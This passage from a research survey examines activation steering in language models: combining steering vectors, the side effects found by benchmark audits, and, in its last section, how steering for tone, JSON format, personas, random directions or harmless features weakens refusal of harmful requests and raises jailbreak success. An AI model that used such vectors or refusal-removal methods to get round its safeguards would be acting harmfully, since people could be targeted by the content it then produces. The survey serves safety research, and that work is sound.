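where $u$ is the direction, $x$ the current activation vector and $\bar z$ the average reading along $u$ when the instruction is present. If that average is 6 and the current reading is 4, the method adds 2. This avoids pushing a text that already complies.

Stolfo and colleagues steered Phi-3 Mini towards a format and a short answer together, and in another test towards using lower case and avoiding a particular word. Compliance with both instructions improved in each test. They tried this on only one small model, though, and they expect problems when instructions conflict. Steering was also much less effective than writing the instruction in the prompt. Across four models, it raised compliance with format instructions from around 10% to around 30%, compared with 60% to 90% for written instructions. Adding steering to the written instruction noticeably improved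 compliance on two of the four models.

Their work on single instructions also shows that a combination can go wrong because one of its vectors was already faulty. A vector they built from requests to avoid a word made the model more likely to use that word, because the requests themselves contain it. They had to build a vector for including the word and subtract it. An operator who combined several vectors without testing each one would have trouble finding such a mistake.

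In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) tested larger models (Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 14 and 32 billion). They steered answers to English questions towards both another language and brevity, applying each kind of steering at the layer where it had worked well alone. Combining the two generally did worse than a prompt that asked for both. They present as a success one answer to a question about vaccination and herd immunity that consists of a few words of ungrammatical German and doesn't mention herd immunity.

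Kang and colleagues suggest that vectors combine better the closer they are to perpendicular. This makes sense mathematically, but their three behaviours give only three pairs to compare, all with cosines near zero. The vectors for language and brevity overlapped only slightly, and only in late layers, so their angle may not explain why that pair did poorly.

In *Aggregate and conquer*, an earlier version of the *Science* paper, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) added weighted sums of vectors at every layer. This got Llama-3.1-8B to give dishonest answers in Shakespearean English. The paper presents these combinations as examples, without measuring how often they work. They show that adding vectors can work, despite the failures van der Weij and colleagues found, but we can't infer from them how many pairs of concepts would combine as well.

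### Letting the text decide which vector acts

Some methods use the activations to decide which vectors are needed, instead of applying every vector at every token. ORBIT measures each token's activations along every target direction and leaves them unchanged if they already point the right way on all of them. Otherwise, it rotates the part of the activations that concerns the chosen traits towards a weighted mixture of the missing ones. Rotation keeps the activations the same length, which avoids the growing push that comes from adding vectors. The full version also makes a small addition after the rotation, because rotation alone has little effect when a trait is barely present in the activations.

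Ghasemi and colleagues tested every combination of one, two or three traits from a set of five: deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy. Some pairs, such as evil and empathy, would be hard even for a human writer to combine. Their "geometric gain" combines the improvements in the target traits, each scored from 0 to 10, and becomes negative if any trait fails to improve. On Llama-3.2-3B, the gain with ORBIT was 4.36 for one trait, 2.32 for two and 0.99 for three, compared with 2.30, 0.49 and 0.11 for plain vector addition. ORBIT's average trait score hardly fell, from 3.99 to 3.75, which suggests that one or two traits increasingly dominated the larger combinations. For conversational tones on the same model, the gain fell from 2.76 for one tone to 0.81 for two and 0.02 for three, which is almost no balanced improvement.

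Other methods use training to control several behaviours at once. *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (2025) trains the steering vectors together with a gate for each behaviour, and encourages the vectors to be sparse and perpendicular to each other. *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) introduces K-Steering, which trains one nonlinear classifier for all the behaviours and uses it to work out how to change the activations. Both methods must be retrained to add a behaviour. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't need this training. It represents each concept with several dimensions and combines concepts using logical operations such as "and".

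The best evidence that joint control is possible comes from Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*. They extended Hsu and colleagues' method, in which a trained rule sets a vector's strength from the current activations. They kept difference-in-means vectors fixed and trained the rules, or gates, for two behaviours while both vectors were active. Each of the 126 pairs joined one of nine target languages to one of 14 behaviours, such as formality, humour or step-by-step reasoning. The scores below, out of 100, combine success on both targets with relevance and are averages over nine models of 2 to 14 billion parameters:

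| Method | All nine languages | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 72.4 | 73.3 | 69.2 |
| Constant vectors | 49.6 | 70.6 | 26.5 |
| K-Steering | 43.2 | 50.8 | 33.7 |
| ORBIT | 48.2 | 77.9 | 22.4 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 | 71.2 | 57.7 |
| Second gate trained with the first fixed | 78.3 | 81.8 | 74.2 |
| Gates trained together | 82.5 | 82.5 | 79.7 |

Constant vectors and ORBIT did far better when the target language was English, so their failure probably comes largely from the difficulty of making a model use another language rather than from combining behaviours. The gates trained together beat prompting by about ten points, and with three targets they scored at least 80 on every model. These models have been trained to avoid some of the behaviours, such as toxicity, which probably lowers the score for prompting.

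Training the gates together also reduced the damage. On two Llama models, accuracy on general-knowledge and commonsense questions was 70.7% without steering, 63.9% with a jointly trained pair of gates and 41.6% with two constant vectors. Guessing would give about 31%. Accuracy fell this far under constant vectors even though the steering directions were nearly perpendicular, so perpendicular directions don't guarantee a safe combination. The changes the two vectors make still add up, particularly when an operator applies both at every layer.

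The two gates had the same sign at 71% of the layers and tokens before joint training and at 39% afterwards, so after training they usually pushed in opposite directions. At many points the model was therefore pushed away from one of its targets, which doesn't fit well with the idea that each vector simply supplies its own behaviour. Hsu and colleagues found that even random directions could work on some tasks once they had trained the strengths. Much of the joint gates' success may likewise come from training rather than from the chosen directions.

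Gurgurov and colleagues trained new gates for every combination of behaviours, using sample answers that show all the target behaviours, so their result is limited evidence that behaviours can be mixed freely. With this method, 36 preferences would need separate gates for each of 630 pairs and 58,905 sets of four. They also never combined two languages or two styles, so the experiment doesn't show whether an operator could set extraversion and agreeableness independently. The gates carried over to some new languages, including Hindi and Czech, and the behaviour vectors worked across languages even though they came from English text.

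In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid training every combination of behaviours. They trained an artificial input token for each of 15 checkable behaviours, such as answering in French or in 50 to 70 words, and another token that means roughly "and". They trained the "and" token on pairs drawn from 11 of the behaviours, then tested it on pairs involving the other four and on sets of three. They report better results than prompting, activation steering or merged fine-tuning, and further gains from adding written instructions. This shows that a model can learn a way of combining behaviours that carries over to new ones. It isn't evidence that steering vectors combine well, because the method changes the input and not the activations inside the network. They also point out that much of the earlier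 work on combined steering lacks a comparison with prompting, and that forcing vectors to be perpendicular requires knowing every behaviour in advance.

### Conversations, reasoning and tools

Few researchers have tested whether combined steering lasts through a long task. Subbiah and colleagues say that interest in steering comes partly from the tendency of prompted models to drift in long conversations, and Stolfo and colleagues add their vectors at every token for a similar reason, but both groups tested only single replies. Ghasemi and colleagues leave conversations of several turns to future work. Kang and colleagues stopped most answers after 64 tokens, or 512 when steering towards brevity. Gurgurov and colleagues steered models towards step-by-step reasoning, but treated it as a style and did not follow the effect through a long chain of reasoning. The models did not use tools, such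 as a search engine or a program that runs code, in any of these experiments.

Steering may work better or worse on long tasks. A steering vector acts on every new token, whereas an instruction at the start of a conversation may lose influence as the text grows. But each steered reply also becomes part of the text the model reads next. If the model tends to continue in the same manner, a strength that suits the first reply may be too high by the tenth. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the strength at every step of generation, because fixed settings tend to oversteer. This might help on long tasks, but someone would have to test it over many turns.

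Small errors would matter more in tool use than in conversation, because a program may reject a request with one misplaced character. If steering caused errors in 2% of a model's tool calls, and the errors were independent, a task that needed 20 correct calls in a row would fail about a third of the time ($1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33$). A judge who rates single replies for coherence could easily miss errors that rare.

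## What steering one behaviour does to the others

Few papers on steering check thoroughly what a vector changes besides its target. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* argues that many either don't measure the loss of performance or measure it in ways that understate it. Two larger audits check side effects more thoroughly. One steers three kinds of behaviour and runs 18 tests on each steered model, and the other steers about 50 behaviours and scores 67 behaviours.

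### Five methods and nine groups of tests

The first audit is *SteeringSafety*, the benchmark by Siu and colleagues. It sorts existing datasets into nine groups. Two groups cover hallucination (contradicting a text the user supplied, and inventing facts), and two cover bias (relying on stereotypes, and agreeing with toxic statements). The others are:

- refusal of harmful requests
- reasoning
- social behaviours: flattery, favouring the developer's own products, posing as a person and trying to prolong the conversation
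- epistemic integrity: resisting common misconceptions, and not quietly altering an opinion when asked to reword it
- normative judgement: moral dilemmas and political opinions

Siu and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to hallucinate less, to show less bias and to stop refusing. They chose to remove refusal because steering toward it makes a model refuse everything.

They assembled five methods from common parts, so that each method is a way of finding a direction combined with a way of applying it. Two methods, DIM and ACE, find a difference in means but don't add it. With $d$ for the direction, scaled to length 1, DIM removes whatever part of the activations lies along it:

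$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d$$

ACE resets an activation's component along $d$ to its average in the contrasting examples. If that component is 5 and the average is 2, DIM makes it 0 and ACE makes it 2. The third method, contrastive activation addition, adds a multiple of $d$ to the activations at the tokens after the user's instruction. The last two methods are PCA, which adds the direction along which activations vary most, and LAT, which adds the direction along which differences between random pairs of activations vary most.

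For each target, the researchers tried every second layer in the middle of the network and, for the three methods that add a vector, whole-number strengths from −3 to 3. This range may have been too narrow, because the selected strength was often −3 or 3, and Qwen models have needed far larger strengths than Llama models in other experiments. DIM and ACE have no strength to set, so the comparison probably favours them.

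Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves. For example, raising a score from 80% to 85% closes a quarter of the gap to 100%, so the effectiveness is 25%. The researchers measure side effects with entanglement, the root mean square change over the untargeted datasets.

### Which behaviours changed

DIM and ACE removed refusal effectively, closing more than half the gap on Llama and Qwen. Bias steering always closed less than 20% of it, and the results for hallucination varied greatly with the model and method. The next table gives the average side effects in percentage points, with the share of the squared change that was for the worse in brackets.

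| Behaviour measured | Refusal removed | Hallucination reduced | Bias reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours | 12.9 (99%) | 4.2 (62%) | 3.7 (67%) |
| Moral dilemmas | 9.7 (92%) | 6.9 (90%) | 3.4 (93%) |
| Epistemic integrity | 6.6 (30%) | 3.1 (61%) | 3.1 (76%) |
| Hallucination | 3.2 (72%) | – | 2.2 (52%) |
| Bias | 2.8 (88%) | 2.9 (83%) | – |
| Reasoning | 0.9 (93%) | 1.1 (91%) | 0.8 (85%) |
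| Refusal | – | 0.8 (70%) | 0.7 (87%) |

On average, reasoning changed by about one point whichever behaviour was the target, while social behaviours and moral judgement changed several times as much. Some individual changes were much larger, with losses of up to 76% on a social behaviour and 26% on moral dilemmas.

The averages for removing refusal also include methods that barely worked. In validation, the three methods that add a vector got the models to comply with only 1% to 7% of harmful requests, compared with 54% to 80% for DIM and ACE. The side effects of DIM and ACE are therefore probably larger than the averages of 12.9 and 9.7 points.

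Removing refusal made flattery and attempts to prolong the conversation more common, possibly because these behaviours are close in meaning to refusal. A model that responds to a request for friendship by saying it is only a program is declining the request, and a model that has lost the tendency to decline may accept. This would fit the mathematics of steering, in which related behaviours shift most. But closeness of meaning doesn't always predict the direction of the shift. In an extra experiment, Siu and colleagues steered Llama towards better answers to moral dilemmas. With two of the methods, the model also became more biased, by both measures, and invented more facts.

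Some of the smaller figures may be largely noise. Each social behaviour has about 110 test prompts, while the two main reasoning tests have 448 and 500. If steering flipped 10% of the answers at random, equally often for better and for worse, the typical net change would be 3 points on 110 prompts and 1.4 points on 500. So the 3.7 points for bias steering on social behaviours could come mostly from random flips. Random flips can't explain the 12.9 points for removing refusal, because 99% of that change was for the worse and random flips would give about 50%. The social behaviour scores are also somewhat uncertain because GPT-4o judged them, and its agreement with people on these tests, corrected for chance, is 0.71, where 1 would be perfect.

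### Effectiveness per unit of side effect

Siu and colleagues compare methods by dividing effectiveness (the improvement in the target behaviour) by entanglement (the side effects on other behaviours). When they used ACE to remove refusal from Qwen, the ratio was 9.68. The steered model complied with 61% of harmful requests in validation, so if the final test went similarly, the side effects came to about 6 points. When they used ACE to reduce hallucination in Gemma, the ratio was −0.96. It is negative because steering made hallucination worse, and its size means that this loss was about as large as the side effects.

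A high ratio can also come from steering that does very little. LAT's ratio for reducing bias in Qwen was 8.37, but its effectiveness was below 20%, so its side effects must have been below 2.4 points. Dividing by such small numbers makes the ratio unstable. For reducing bias with DIM, the ratio was −2.75 on the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, 0.54 with 3 billion and 6.88 with 7 billion. An operator therefore needs to see effectiveness and side effects separately.

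Two methods with the same target can have different side effects. PCA and contrastive activation addition both made Llama invent fewer facts, but PCA made it contradict supplied texts less often, while contrastive activation addition made it do so more often. If many vectors can steer a behaviour about equally well, as the mathematics suggests, an audit's results apply only to the vector and model it tested.

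### Political views moved in opposite directions

In the clearest example, Siu and colleagues steered Gemma and Llama to stop hallucinating claims that contradict supplied texts. Both models improved, but their political answers also shifted, Gemma's to the left and Llama's to the right. The largest shifts from hallucination steering were 28% to the left and 25% to the right according to the paper, but 19% and 21% according to the abstract on the conference's website.

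None of the training examples was meant to concern politics. Siu and colleagues hypothesise that the cause is superposition, the packing of many features into overlapping directions. This would explain the opposite signs, since each model learns its own arrangement of directions and an accidental overlap can be positive or negative.

The design of the test may explain why the shifts were so large. It presents a left-leaning and a right-leaning opinion and counts which one the model prefers. If steering changes an answer's log-odds by 1, a probability of 50% can rise to 73%, but a probability of 99% stays above 97%. A small change can therefore reverse many political answers where the two options were almost equally likely, while leaving confident answers to factual questions as they were.

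The shifts may also be hard to see in what the model writes. When asked to choose between two permitted answers, the steered Llama model gave neither about two thirds of the time, and Gemma did so about a third of the time. The researchers therefore compared the probabilities of the two answers, which shows a leaning that a user reading the replies would often have missed because the model made no choice.

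### Why a stable reasoning score is weak evidence

It would be easy to conclude from the reasoning scores that steering leaves a model's intelligence alone. There are several reasons for doubt.

Some of the tests left the models little room to get worse. Siu and colleagues also tried LongBench v2, which asks multiple-choice questions about long documents. Without steering, Llama answered 26.1% of the questions correctly, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Its accuracy therefore couldn't fall much, even if steering badly affected its reading.

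The tests also required very little written reasoning. On the main multiple-choice tests the model produced a single token, so steering could not disrupt a long argument. *SteeringSafety* cut off other answers after 64 tokens. By default, the researchers had also already rejected any vector that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions, which favours vectors that do well on single-token tests.

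An unchanged score can hide changed answers. If steering turns 40 correct answers wrong and 40 wrong answers correct on a 500-question test, accuracy stays the same although 16% of the results have changed. Izawa and colleagues found with personas that exam scores can hold steady while open-ended text deteriorates badly. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap for edits to a model's stored knowledge. Full responses showed promotional content, occasional hate speech and more willingness to use deception, none of which was clear from single-token scores.

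Even an excellent reasoning test would measure only reasoning. A steering vector at right angles to whatever the model uses for reasoning can still point towards flattery. The figures are low for reasoning but high for social behaviours, which suggests that this happens.

### How a bias score can hide the wrong change

Average scores can also be misleading about the behaviour being steered. Raedler, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, steered pretrained and fine-tuned models against social bias. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype. The aggregate bias scores did not show this difference.

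An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model can complete a sentence in three ways, and the score is the probability of the non-stereotyped completion minus that of the stereotyped one:

| Completion | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | 45% | 45% |
| Non-stereotyped | 35% | 50% |
| Unrelated | 20% | 5% |
| Score | −10 | +5 |

The score improves by 15 points, but the model produces the stereotype exactly as often as before. Only the probability of the unrelated completion has fallen. Checking all three probabilities would show this.

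Raedler and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning squeezes activations into fewer directions, so unrelated behaviours overlap more. If so, the problem matters in practice, because nearly all the models people use are fine-tuned. But this is a hypothesis from a workshop paper about one kind of behaviour, and it needs testing on others.

### Steering fifty behaviours and measuring sixty-seven

*SteeringSafety* steers only refusal, hallucination and bias, so it can't show whether side effects are typical of steering in general. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) builds a difference-in-means vector for each of 67 behaviours, from concision to detecting harmful intent. Between 47 and 52 of the vectors worked, depending on the model (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B or Qwen2.5-7B).

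They applied each working vector at five strengths to 96 prompts, including coding problems, angry complaints and requests for stories. Another language model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, from 1 to 4. For each pair of behaviours, they fitted a straight line to the scores and used it to calculate how much one behaviour changed as they steered the other across its usable range of strengths. That range excluded strengths that produced degenerate text, so the side effects aren't simply the result of steering too hard.

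Steering one behaviour caused a statistically significant change in 22 to 33 others on average, or 33% to 50% of the pairs tested. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale three points wide, while steering in random directions changed scores by about 0.007 points. In the smaller Gemma model, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, and steering the detection of harmful intent changed nine. These counts are probably too low, because the experiment couldn't reliably detect effects smaller than about 0.1 points.

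One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in these effects. Vectors that increased initiative also tended to produce longer explanations and more guidance and to reduce concision, while vectors that reduced initiative tended to do the opposite. The side effects varied along only about five effective dimensions, compared with 23 to 26 when the researchers shuffled the data. This makes it harder to control several behaviours at once. An operator who wants an assistant that takes the initiative but keeps its answers short has to steer against the main pattern. This may still be possible, since about half of the significant effects remained much the same after the researchers removed that pattern, but it will probably require stronger steering.

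Often, steering one behaviour changed a second, but steering the second either didn't change the first or changed it in the opposite direction. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours where steering each one significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

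This may look paradoxical, but it follows from the difference between a steering vector and a readout. Suppose the steering vectors for behaviours A and B are $v_A = (1, 0)$ and $v_B = (0.6, 0.8)$, and the model reads the two behaviours with $w_A = (1, -1)$ and $w_B = (0.5, 0.875)$. Each vector raises its own behaviour:

$$v_A \cdot w_A = 1, \qquad v_B \cdot w_B = 0.3 + 0.7 = 1$$

But their effects on each other have opposite signs:

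$$v_A \cdot w_B = 0.5, \qquad v_B \cdot w_A = 0.6 - 0.8 = -0.2$$

The cosine similarity between the two steering vectors is 0.6 whichever one the operator applies, so it can't correctly predict two different effects. In the experiments, cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best alternative measure of similarity explained 23%. Checking the angle between two vectors is easy and common, but it is a poor substitute for measuring the side effects directly.

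### Limiting the change in output

The first remedy in *SteeringSafety* is to reject vectors that disturb the model too much. For each combination of layer and strength, Siu and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities with and without steering on ordinary instructions. They measured the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for probabilities $p$ and $q$ is

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

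They rejected any combination with an average above 0.1. If only two tokens were possible, each with a probability of 50%, steering could shift the probabilities to about 71% and 29% before reaching this limit.

Without the limit, steering against refusal and hallucination was more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. Part of the limit's benefit comes from weaker steering. In PCA steering to stop Llama contradicting supplied texts, the limit reduced the steering strength from 3 to 1 and the validation score from 65.5% to 49.3%. On Gemma, no DIM vector for removing refusal satisfied the limit.

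Many side effects remain with the limit on, including those in the table above, which come from the default setting. The limit checks only the first token of replies to ordinary instructions, so it can't detect a vector that changes how a model handles a moral dilemma or a lonely user. In some cases it has no effect. When steering Gemma and Qwen against toxic statements, the researchers chose the same layers and strengths with the limit as without it.

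### Steering only some of the prompts

The second remedy is conditional steering. Siu and colleagues applied the steering vector only if the cosine similarity between the prompt's activations and a reference direction passed a threshold. They dropped the limit on output change when they used this gate.

The gate worked very well for refusal. Steering was as effective as without the limit, and entanglement stayed close to its level with the limit. For hallucination, the gate was usually the most effective of the three settings, with slightly more entanglement than under the limit. It did poorly for bias, which Siu and colleagues attribute to the bias questions being similar to the ordinary instructions they used to calibrate the gate.

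Their own figures don't fit that explanation well. On Llama, every gate for stereotype questions separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly, with F1 scores of at least 0.96 out of 1. The gates may instead have learned to recognise the format. The stereotype questions are multiple-choice and the calibration instructions aren't, so a gate might also open for multiple-choice questions about science or morality. Calibrating the gate on a mixture of formats would test this.

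Serious side effects remained even with the gate. When Llama was steered to stop contradicting supplied texts, it became far more biased, gave worse answers to moral dilemmas and complied with some harmful requests. Steering Qwen to rely less on stereotypes could make it agree more with toxic statements.

The benchmark also favours conditional steering, because it measures side effects on datasets other than the target's. If the gate stays closed on those datasets, the measured side effects disappear. But when the gate opens, the whole vector is applied, including its effects on other behaviours. If a user's question needed steering against hallucination and also raised a moral problem, the vector would also affect how the model handled the moral problem. The benchmark doesn't test such cases.

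### Training, forecasting and prompting

A third approach is to train the model or the intervention so that other behaviour stays the same. In 2024, Stickland and colleagues proposed training a model to give nearly the same output on harmless prompts with steering as without it, and then using the steering vector. This addresses the side effects directly, but it changes the model's weights and does not guarantee the same result on prompts unlike those used in training.

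Most later methods train the intervention and leave the model unchanged. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods and found that trained interventions generally had fewer side effects, for a given effect on the target, than vectors calculated from averages. On Gemma-2-9B, a method that trains a vector and a gate at every layer raised expression of the target by 1.30 points out of 2, but it still lowered the other measures by an average of 0.12 on the study's normalised scale. For prompts in languages other than English, steering often kept its effect on the target, but answers became less relevant and less fluent.

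Ong and colleagues try instead to predict side effects, so that an operator can decide in advance whether to use a vector. They use unsteered text to learn how a change at one layer affects a later layer, then measure the result with a probe for each behaviour. The method correctly predicted whether a behaviour would rise or fall in 68% to 78% of the major side effects it flagged. It can help an operator choose which behaviours to test first, but it can't replace testing because it gets roughly a quarter of the directions wrong.

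An operator could also ask for the behaviour in words. In Yang and colleagues' tests on two Gemma models, no activation-steering method had a stronger effect than the main prompting baseline on either model without causing more side effects. But prompting has side effects too. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) found that when people's requests specified one property of a text, such as its reading level, other properties often changed as well, even with strong models. Rewording the prompts didn't help. Generating many answers and keeping the best one did, but it took much more computation. Further training with reinforcement learning made the models follow requests more accurately but didn't remove the side effects.

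## Whether harmless steering weakens refusal of harmful requests

The most dangerous side effect of steering is that it can make models refuse fewer harmful requests. Companies train models to refuse such requests, and an operator who adds a vector for tone or formatting expects the model to keep refusing them. Four studies found that steered models often refuse less, though the size of the drop varies enormously between models.

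Steering can remove refusal on purpose. The usual explanation comes from *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, which proposes that many kinds of harmful request produce one common feature in the residual stream, and that the model refuses when this feature is present. In support of this, the researchers found a direction in several models that stopped the model refusing when they erased it and made the model refuse when they added it. A vector meant for harmless steering might therefore weaken refusal if it points partly opposite to this direction.

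### Targets close to refusal

We would expect the most trouble from vectors that target refusal itself. Goyal and Daumé used five methods to make models refuse fewer borderline requests, like the one about the prop knife. They tested each steered model on plain harmful requests, and then on 100 harmful requests combined with 25 jailbreaks. The table gives percentages before steering, followed by the range over the five methods:

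| Model | Answers borderline requests | Safe on harmful requests | Safe under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84 → 88–94 | 97 → 87–98 | 55 → 25–36 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84 → 88–94 | 88 → 85–93 | 60 → 42–55 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68 → 84–100 | 95 → 87–96 | 92 → 77–84 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63 → 72–81 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44–50 |

Most of the loss of safety appeared only under jailbreaks. On the larger Llama model, the methods that reduced over-refusal most also tended to lose the most safety under jailbreaks, so part of the difference between methods may come from how strongly each one steered the model.

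Goyal and Daumé found that a jailbreak moves the activations of a harmful request close to those of harmless ones, so a vector that makes the model more likely to answer harmless requests will also act on the jailbroken request. The problem occurs outside refusal as well. When they steered the same Llama model to rely on a supplied text over what it learned in training, it also relied on irrelevant texts, and its accuracy on questions with a distracting passage fell from 46% to between 21% and 25%.

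Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Steering Externalities* that steering weakened refusal even without a jailbreak. They built a compliance vector from harmless instructions only, then gave three steered models 400 harmful requests. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer rose from 2% to 38.5%, while the number of harmless requests refused fell from two out of 100 to zero.

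That trade-off is very bad, but the experiment probably makes it look worse than it would be for a careful developer. Xiong and colleagues chose the steering strength for good answers to harmless questions and a low refusal rate on harmful ones. Goyal and Daumé chose strengths that widened the gap between borderline and harmful requests, which may be why plain refusal mostly persisted in their tests.

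### Targets with no connection to refusal

Xiong and colleagues also steered the models to answer in JSON, a format for structured data. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON from 61% to 74%, but it also raised the share of harmful requests the model answered from 0% to 11.5%. When a program rewrote each request repeatedly to get past the model's refusal, it succeeded 77% of the time without steering, 89% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector. Two other automated attacks succeeded on only two and three more requests out of 50 with the JSON vector than without steering, which could be due to chance.

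The evidence on JSON depends heavily on who judges the answers. Xiong and colleagues had two classifiers measure how often the models refused another set of harmful requests. Each cell gives the first classifier's figure, then the second's:

| Model | No steering | Compliance vector | JSON vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 85% / 90% | 79% / 83% | 75% / 86% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 25% / 86% | 11% / 30% | 23% / 83% |
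| Gemma-7B-it | 85% / 90% | 53% / 68% | 70% / 85% |

The two classifiers give very different results for the unsteered Llama-3 model, so at least one of them is badly wrong there. By the second classifier's measure, JSON steering lowered refusal by only three to five points. By both measures, refusal fell in every case, and the compliance vector lowered it severely in Gemma. The version of *Steering Externalities* presented at a 2026 conference reports that vectors for truthfulness and better reasoning also weakened safety.

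Steering with personality and opinion vectors can make a model refuse harmful requests more or less often. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) applied contrastive activation addition to six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, with vectors for behaviours such as openness, sycophancy and opposition to LGBTQ rights. Without a jailbreak, steering usually changed the share of harmful requests that succeeded by less than 15 percentage points. With simple jailbreaks, the change ranged from a 57-point increase to a 50-point decrease.

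Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made jailbreaks more successful, which is plausible for traits that involve going along with people. Other effects are harder to predict from the behaviour's name. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, a vector for "self-awareness" raised compliance with plain harmful requests from 4% to 42%, whereas steering towards coordination with other AI systems made models more resistant. The vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights strengthened refusal, but it also made the Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests.

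Even steering in a random direction, with no behavioural target, can weaken refusal. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, using 100 harmful requests. In the conference version, compliance rose from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model. An earlier version reported 2% to 27%, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Larger models were not clearly more resistant, since the rate in the earlier version was about 6% for Falcon3-7B and about 25% for Llama-3-70B.

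Steering with sparse autoencoder features for harmless concepts weakened refusal about as much as steering with random directions. Of 1,000 features that Korznikov and colleagues tested on Llama-3.1-8B, 353 made the model comply with at least five of the 100 harmful requests, by their later count (their first was 668). One of the most damaging features represented "brand identity", which an operator might well use to control writing style. It also weakened refusal when they applied it through a public steering service at default settings.

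### Overlap with the refusal direction

Li and colleagues tested the obvious explanation, that these vectors happen to point away from the refusal direction. They compared each vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction with its effect on one kind of jailbreak. The cosine explained 85% to 91% of the variation in that effect in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B. The significance level reported for Qwen2.5-3B implies a sample of only about nine vectors, so the percentages are rough, but the same strong pattern in five models is unlikely to be chance.

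They then removed each vector's component along the refusal direction and steered again. The effect on refusal shrank by only 11% to 25% on average, whereas it should have disappeared if that component were the whole cause. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, for example, the average change in jailbreak success under one attack fell from 20.6 points to 17.4.

The two results are compatible if the refusal direction captures only part of what the model uses to refuse. Suppose the measured direction is $r = (1, 0)$, but refusal depends on the activations' component along $w = (0.6, 0.8)$. Adding the steering vector $v = (-0.6, -0.8)$ lowers that component by 1. Removing the part of $v$ along $r$ leaves $(0, -0.8)$, which still lowers it by 0.64. If vectors that oppose $r$ also tend to oppose the rest of $w$, a vector's cosine with $r$ will predict the damage well, even though removing the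 part along $r$ repairs little of it. Li and colleagues likewise suggest that refusal occupies several dimensions, and add that later layers may restore the removed component.

One of the researchers behind *The Rogue Scalpel* argues that overlap with the refusal direction doesn't explain their results. A random direction among 4,096 dimensions has less than a 0.1% chance of being close to the refusal direction, yet 387 of 1,000 random directions broke refusal on at least five requests. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a vector can have a component along the refusal direction without being close to it, and about half of all random directions point slightly away from refusal. Still, the typical cosine is 0.016, so that component is small even when the steering is strong.

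The second argument is better. A constant vector shifts a linear readout by the same amount on every request, so a vector that overcomes a firm refusal should also overcome every weaker one. But Korznikov and colleagues found that a feature that worked on one request was often hardly more likely than average to work on another, and no feature worked on even half of the 100 requests.

But another of their findings supports a limited role for overlap. Random vectors that had broken refusal on a single request shared a component, and steering with it made models about four times as likely to comply with other harmful requests as steering with a random vector did. The increase was more than tenfold on Falcon3-7B, but Qwen2.5-32B became less likely to comply. So in most of these models, some direction weakens refusal quite broadly, although a random vector's effect depends mostly on the request.

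I think the two groups disagree less than it seems, because they tested different vectors. Vectors for sycophancy or openness are related in meaning to refusal and can overlap with it substantially, while random directions barely overlap with any given direction.

### Disturbance and the opening of the reply

Random vectors may weaken refusal just by disturbing the model. Refusal could depend on a computation that any strong enough vector can disrupt while leaving the model fluent. This would explain why features for harmless concepts did no worse than random directions. It is harder to reconcile with the finding that some of Li and colleagues' vectors strengthened refusal. Disturbance could make jailbreaks fail more often, because garbled answers don't count as successful attacks, but it wouldn't so readily explain why the model also refused more harmless requests.

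Reversing a vector that weakens refusal would help to distinguish these explanations. The reversed vector should strengthen refusal if overlap is responsible, and weaken it if disturbance is responsible.

Xiong and colleagues emphasise the first few words of the reply. Models usually refuse with a stock opening such as an apology, and a model that starts with "Sure" or an opening bracket tends to go on to answer. To test this, they took harmful answers written by another model and compared the steered and unsteered models' next-token probabilities at each token. The difference was largest in the first few tokens and then fell quickly.

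That pattern fits their account, but it would probably appear whatever the cause. Once both models are given the beginning of a harmful answer, both are likely to predict more of it, so their probabilities converge. A changed opening is also compatible with the other explanations, since overlap or disturbance could cause it. The model can also comply without a changed opening. In one example from Korznikov and colleagues, the steered model's answer began with a refusal to write a scam email and then included one.

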